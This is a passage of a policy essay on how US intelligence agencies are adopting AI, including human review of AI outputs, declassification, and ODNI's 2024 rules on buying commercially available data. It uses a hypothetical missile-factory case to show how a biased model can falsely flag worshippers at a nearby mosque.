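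The CIA's plans go beyond the routine work that Dixon wanted to automate. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reported a speech on 9 April 2026 by Michael Ellis, the agency's deputy director. He said that AI had recently generated an intelligence report for the first time in the CIA's history. The planned AI coworkers would help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That is hard to reconcile with using AI to help draft key judgments, because these are the main conclusions of an intelligence report. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft may edit the wording without considering a different conclusion.

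Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. An officer could then be accountable for thousands of steps he or she had not reviewed. Managers of people are also accountable for work they have not reviewed, but they rely on knowing their staff and on the staff's fear of being caught. An officer in charge of AI agents would need substitutes, such as tests, records and the power to stop an agent.

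### How much review is enough

The best argument for less review is the shortage of analysts, which was also Souleles's reason for wanting AI in 2020. If NGA required an analyst to approve every ship count, it would have to leave many images unexamined. Review also takes time. According to a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an analyst may get a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, validate and approve them. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* that CIA Director John Ratcliffe, who led ODNI when it issued the 2020 principles, said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists. A hurried reviewer who approves everything also adds delay and false reassurance without catching many errors.

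Clayton made part of the opposite case in his answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee. He said AI can reflect bias, invent information and "create a false sense of confidence" unless agencies test it rigorously and keep evaluating it. He wanted it "anchored in human accountability". Software also tends to repeat its mistakes. One tired reviewer may miss the sentence on page 7, but software that cannot recognize that kind of clue will miss it in every report from the same source. The opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argued that trusted judgment becomes more valuable as information moves faster. It called for agencies to redesign their standards for work that includes AI, and did not treat delay as a reason to drop validation.

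Of the two jobs Dixon described, declassification needs more review than counting ships in imagery. NGA can correct a wrong ship count when the next image arrives, so it could reasonably publish routine counts with a label and check a sample, as long as nobody uses them to choose targets. An agency cannot take back a published secret, and Dixon told CSIS that exposing a source was something an agency would not want to do "very often, if ever".

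Checking a sample is also much less reassuring in declassification. Suppose software clears 10,000 documents, and reviewers read 500 of them at random and find no secrets. Even if the reviewers never miss anything, they can be only about 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of the documents contain a secret, so almost 60 still could. That may be acceptable for old office correspondence, but not for reports from human sources. Clayton, who agreed that overclassification is a problem, told the committee in July 2026 that he would encourage agencies to explore AI for declassification, four years after Dixon described the same idea.

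## Civil liberties and bias in the use of purchased data

Dixon spoke about civil liberties more often than about explainability or human review, but usually as a general duty of intelligence work. In *Statement for the Record*, prepared for her confirmation hearing on 20 July 2021, she wrote that agencies would have to adopt new approaches "while also protecting privacy and civil liberties". She mentioned accelerating technological change but not AI. At the hearing, Senator Marco Rubio asked whether intelligence agencies, as distinct from law enforcement, need a link to a foreign threat before they collect and analyze information on what an American is doing. Dixon agreed that "there has to be a foreign nexus", according to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022).

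She was more specific in her written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee, where she wrote that the biggest challenge for privacy and civil liberties was keeping protections up to date with technology. She thought this would take privacy-protecting technology, clear rules and effective oversight. She also wrote that agencies had only recently recognized the need for openness, since strong protections do not build trust "if the public does not know they exist". Elsewhere in the answers, she wanted agencies to make more use of what industry sells. She gave satellite imagery as her example of commercially available information, meaning data that anyone can buy.

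Dixon's most direct remark on AI and civil liberties came on 3 August 2023, at an event held by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a trade association. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Office of National Intelligence Adopting AI for Data Processing* (2023), she said that ODNI would adopt AI "incrementally" and was building civil liberties protections into its models as it used AI more. The article paraphrases her comment about protections and gives no details. It could mean a filter that hides Americans' names or a log of every search, which protect people in very different ways.

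In the second half of 2023, Dixon gave the opening speech at the Intel Summit, a conference for agencies and contractors. She said that agencies needed to keep building trust as they developed AI and used more public information, because there was "a lot of suspicion of the Intelligence Community". Many people were worried about the data it could buy. GovCon Wire's *Strategic Competition & Data Take Center Stage* reported her saying that officials would have to make the public and Congress more comfortable, and were working on a framework "that we will put out publicly". It is unclear from the reported remarks whether she meant that agencies should explain themselves better or accept tighter limits.

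Dixon spoke about trust again on 6 May 2024 in a speech at a satellite imagery conference, published as *PDDNI Dixon As-Delivered Remarks at GEOINT 2024 Symposium* (2024). Speaking about intelligence in general, she said that agencies must always safeguard Americans' privacy and civil liberties and be as transparent as they can. She later said that agencies can apply AI to their vast quantities of data only if they can integrate data from different sources. She did not connect this point to her earlier remarks, although data often become intrusive when combined.

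### Why AI makes purchased data more revealing

Companies collect personal data through phones, cars and household appliances, and brokers sell it to almost anyone. A single location record, usually a phone identifier, a time and a pair of coordinates, tells a buyer very little. Several months of records from the same phone show where it is at night, which is probably its owner's home, and may also show visits to a clinic, a church or a protest. An analyst could work this out by hand for a few phones, but software can do it for millions and match the results with other purchased data.

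ODNI gave much the same reason for regulating these purchases. In its *Statement on the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), it warned that even data that seem harmless on their own can "in the aggregate raise significant privacy and civil liberty concerns" when someone has enough data and sophisticated tools, including AI.

Agencies can also buy data without a judge's approval. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a suspect's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency nevertheless bought American phone location data without a warrant, according to the Washington Examiner's January 2021 report *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*. Such purchases are also hard to reconcile with the rule Dixon accepted from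 Rubio, because a large dataset may include thousands of Americans with no connection to a foreign threat. Her exchange with Rubio did not cover such purchases.

### ODNI's 2024 policy

ODNI released its policy on 8 May 2024, two days after Dixon's speech (ODNI, 2024). An advisory panel had recommended common standards, and every agency head had accepted the recommendation. The *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024) directed agencies to adopt the policy by August.

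Some of its rules apply to all commercially available information. Agencies must make a reasonable effort to find out where the data came from, and must assess the data's quality, including any underlying biases where appropriate. They may not use the data to disadvantage people because of their race, religion or certain other traits, or to take action against someone solely for exercising constitutional rights.

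Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data. They cover any dataset that an agency buys, or gets as a free trial, and expects to identify a substantial number of Americans or to contain more than a minimal amount of intimate information about them, such as their health, religion, politics or daily movements. Before the purchase, staff must establish that the agency needs the data and has legal authority to acquire it. They must also assess the risks to privacy and security, consider whether filtered or anonymized data would be enough, and decide whether the value of the data probably outweighs the risks they cannot reduce. The head of the agency, or a senior official acting for the head, must approve the purchase. In an emergency, the agency can buy the data first and complete these steps promptly afterwards.

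The rules are looser once an agency has bought the data. An agency that decides it needs extra safeguards chooses one or more from a list or comes up with its own. The options include additional training and requiring a senior official's approval before anyone searches for a known American. An agency could therefore choose only the training and let analysts run those searches without that approval.

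The policy does not mention AI. The closest it comes is an optional safeguard for "data mining", though a research exemption may matter more. An agency that wants sensitive data only for research and development can skip the stricter rules if it notifies ODNI first and a review board oversees the work. It must do the full assessment before using the data for anything else. But ODNI did not specify whether using a model that researchers trained on the data counts as using the data, so an agency could benefit from the purchase without ever doing the assessment.

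ODNI published the policy, as Dixon had promised at the Intel Summit, and in more detail than she had described. Her other goal, making the public more comfortable, depends partly on what agencies disclose about their purchases. ODNI committed to publishing a report every two years. Late in 2024 it reissued the policy as a memorandum, also titled *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), with nearly the same rules and a new requirement for an annual report to Congress. As of its September 2026 source review, the online tracker *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* had not verified that ODNI had delivered either report.

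### Buying phone location records

In an invented example, an agency wants to know who works at a foreign missile factory. A broker offers six months of location records from 2 million phones in the region.

The purpose is ordinary foreign intelligence, but most of the phones never go near the factory. ODNI tells agencies to limit sensitive data as far as the task allows, so the agency should request data on only the 41,200 phones that came within two kilometers of the factory. Under the 2020 AI ethics framework, staff should also consider whether they need AI at all. If the agency only wants to know whether the factory has a night shift, it could count the phones there at each hour without tracking anyone home.

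The lawyers then look for legal authority and consider whether the Privacy Act applies. Suppose 60 of the phones belong to Americans, including journalists, aid workers and people visiting relatives. Six months of records would show a lot about their lives, but ODNI defines a sensitive dataset by the phrase "greater than de minimis volume" and gives no number. One agency might consider 60 people too few to matter and skip the stricter rules, while another might follow them. If the first agency knew of the other's decision, it would have to explain the difference in its annual report to ODNI.

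Finding the 60 Americans would also be hard. The Defense Intelligence Agency's vendor did not label its data as American or foreign, according to the Washington Examiner, so the agency sorted the records as they arrived. It put U.S. location points in a separate database, which staff could search only with several levels of approval. This method would not protect the 60 Americans near the factory, because it sorts records by the phone's location, not its owner.

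The data are also incomplete. The factory's engineers leave their phones at home for security reasons, so the dataset includes only 200 workers, mostly drivers and cleaners. A careful check of the data's quality before the purchase might reveal this gap. A second problem appears only after the purchase, when the agency uses a model to flag phones whose owners seem to work at the factory. A mosque stands beside the gate, and 1,000 of the phones belong to people who pray there regularly.

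| Phone owners | Phones | Flagged as workers | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Worshippers at the mosque | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Other people nearby | 40,000 | 120 | 0.3% |

The model classifies 98.9% of the phones correctly, but a worshipper is 100 times as likely as anyone else nearby to be wrongly flagged. If the agency passes the flagged names to a partner government, 300 people could be in trouble because of where they pray. The agency has probably not broken the purchased-data policy's rule on religion, because it was trying to find factory workers.

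The 2020 framework helps more with this second problem, because its definition of undesired bias does not depend on the agency's intent. The developers might remove many of the false alarms by having the model consider how long each visit lasts. But the framework would also let an agency in a hurry accept the 300 false alarms and write down why.

### Analysts' biases and biased models

Dixon's 2022 remarks on bias were about human bias. She told CSIS that analysts always question their hypotheses and try to keep their own biases out of their work, and she thought the public would be less vulnerable to disinformation if more people read social media the same way. She did not mention biased algorithms in that conversation, in her written answers to the Senate or in the GEOINT speech, and press reports of her two talks in 2023 do not mention them either. These sources don't show whether she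 saw biased algorithms as a separate problem.

The two kinds of bias need different remedies. An analyst who expects the missile factory to expand may assume that every new phone belongs to a new employee, and a colleague can challenge that assumption. The model's mistake doesn't depend on anyone's expectations, and an analyst who reviews the flagged phones one at a time may clear some of the worshippers without noticing that they account for 300 of the 420 false alarms.

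To find that pattern, someone has to compare the model's errors across groups, which means working out who goes to the mosque. Testing for bias can therefore require the kind of information that ODNI treats as sensitive when it concerns Americans. An agency could let a small team compare the errors and give analysts only the totals.

Dixon's advice to analysts would still be useful. Someone who already suspects the mosque may see 300 flagged worshippers as confirmation, when the model flagged them only because they live or pray near a factory.

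### The critics' case and the officials' reply

Civil liberties groups object that intelligence agencies largely supervise themselves. During the Biden administration, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union made this case and urged Congress and the White House to strengthen oversight of national security AI. They pointed to new White House guidance that required federal agencies to disclose their uses of AI and manage the risks, but exempted the Intelligence Community.

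Some critics also want to ban certain uses of AI outright. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs, asked for comments before its public forum on AI on 11 July 2024. EPIC (2024) replied that the government should not use facial recognition for surveillance at all, and that any other use of AI needs robust safeguards. That position conflicts with ODNI's 2020 framework, which does not rule out any technology in advance. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology spoke at the forum about the risks to privacy and civil liberties (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024).

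The critics' best evidence concerns secrecy. In a letter to the director of national intelligence in early 2024, Senator Ron Wyden wrote that the Defense Department had refused his 2021 request to release unclassified information about its purchases of Americans' data. The department agreed to release it only after he blocked the nominee for director of the National Security Agency. Most people cannot force such a disclosure, and they cannot challenge a purchase in court if they never learn of it.

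ODNI replied that existing law already protects privacy, and that lawyers, privacy officers and compliance staff inside the agencies enforce it. It said agencies also need to know what adversaries can learn from the same data. Its example of the value of commercial data was the satellite images that helped the United States warn allies about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. Dixon had also used imagery as her example in 2021. But satellite images of Russian tanks do not show where an American sleeps or prays, so the example has little bearing on whether agencies should buy phone records.

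Agencies have a good reason to hide the source of a dataset. If the managers of the missile factory learned which phone apps supplied the broker's data, they could ban those apps. But an agency could keep the source secret and still publish how many times it searched its purchased data for Americans.

The complaint that the rules are voluntary applies more to the 2020 documents than to the 2024 policy, which agencies must follow. The policy's greater weakness is that it doesn't require agencies to get approval from a court or any other outside body before they buy or search the data. The purchases have continued. In March 2026 Wyden asked the heads of the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency whether they still bought location data, according to Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data*. The FBI's director acknowledged that the bureau was buying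 private data on Americans, according to Gizmodo's *Kash Patel Admits the FBI Is Buying Private Data on Americans*. Wyden called the practice an "outrageous end run around the Fourth Amendment".

### The October 2024 bans and the Board

In May 2024, agencies still had no common AI rules beyond guidance such as the 2020 principles and were setting their own limits, The Washington Times (2024) reported. A framework issued with President Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 set common rules, including a list of forbidden uses that applied for about a year and a half. Among other things, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion or political views from biometric data alone. They also could not remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

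These bans would have stopped an agency from using AI to follow Americans just because they attended a mosque. They would probably not have covered the 300 false alarms near the missile factory, which came from a badly designed model and not from a decision to target worshippers.

President Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026, which appears to have ended the companion framework too. Agencies must still obey the Constitution and anti-discrimination laws, which already prohibited some of the same conduct. The purchased-data policy also prohibits punishing people solely for exercising their rights, but it applies only to commercially available information. The policy was still on ODNI's list in July 2026, but ODNI says in *Policies* that it is reviewing the Intelligence Community's policies for "compliance with Executive direction".

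The Board had already lost much of its power in January 2025, when Trump dismissed its three Democratic members and left it without a quorum. Beth Williams, the remaining member, said soon afterwards that the staff were continuing existing projects and could publish reports with her approval. A staff report can expose a problem, but it carries less weight than findings that members of both parties have voted for. While the Board lacks a quorum, Congress is the main outside check on what data agencies buy and how they use AI to search it.
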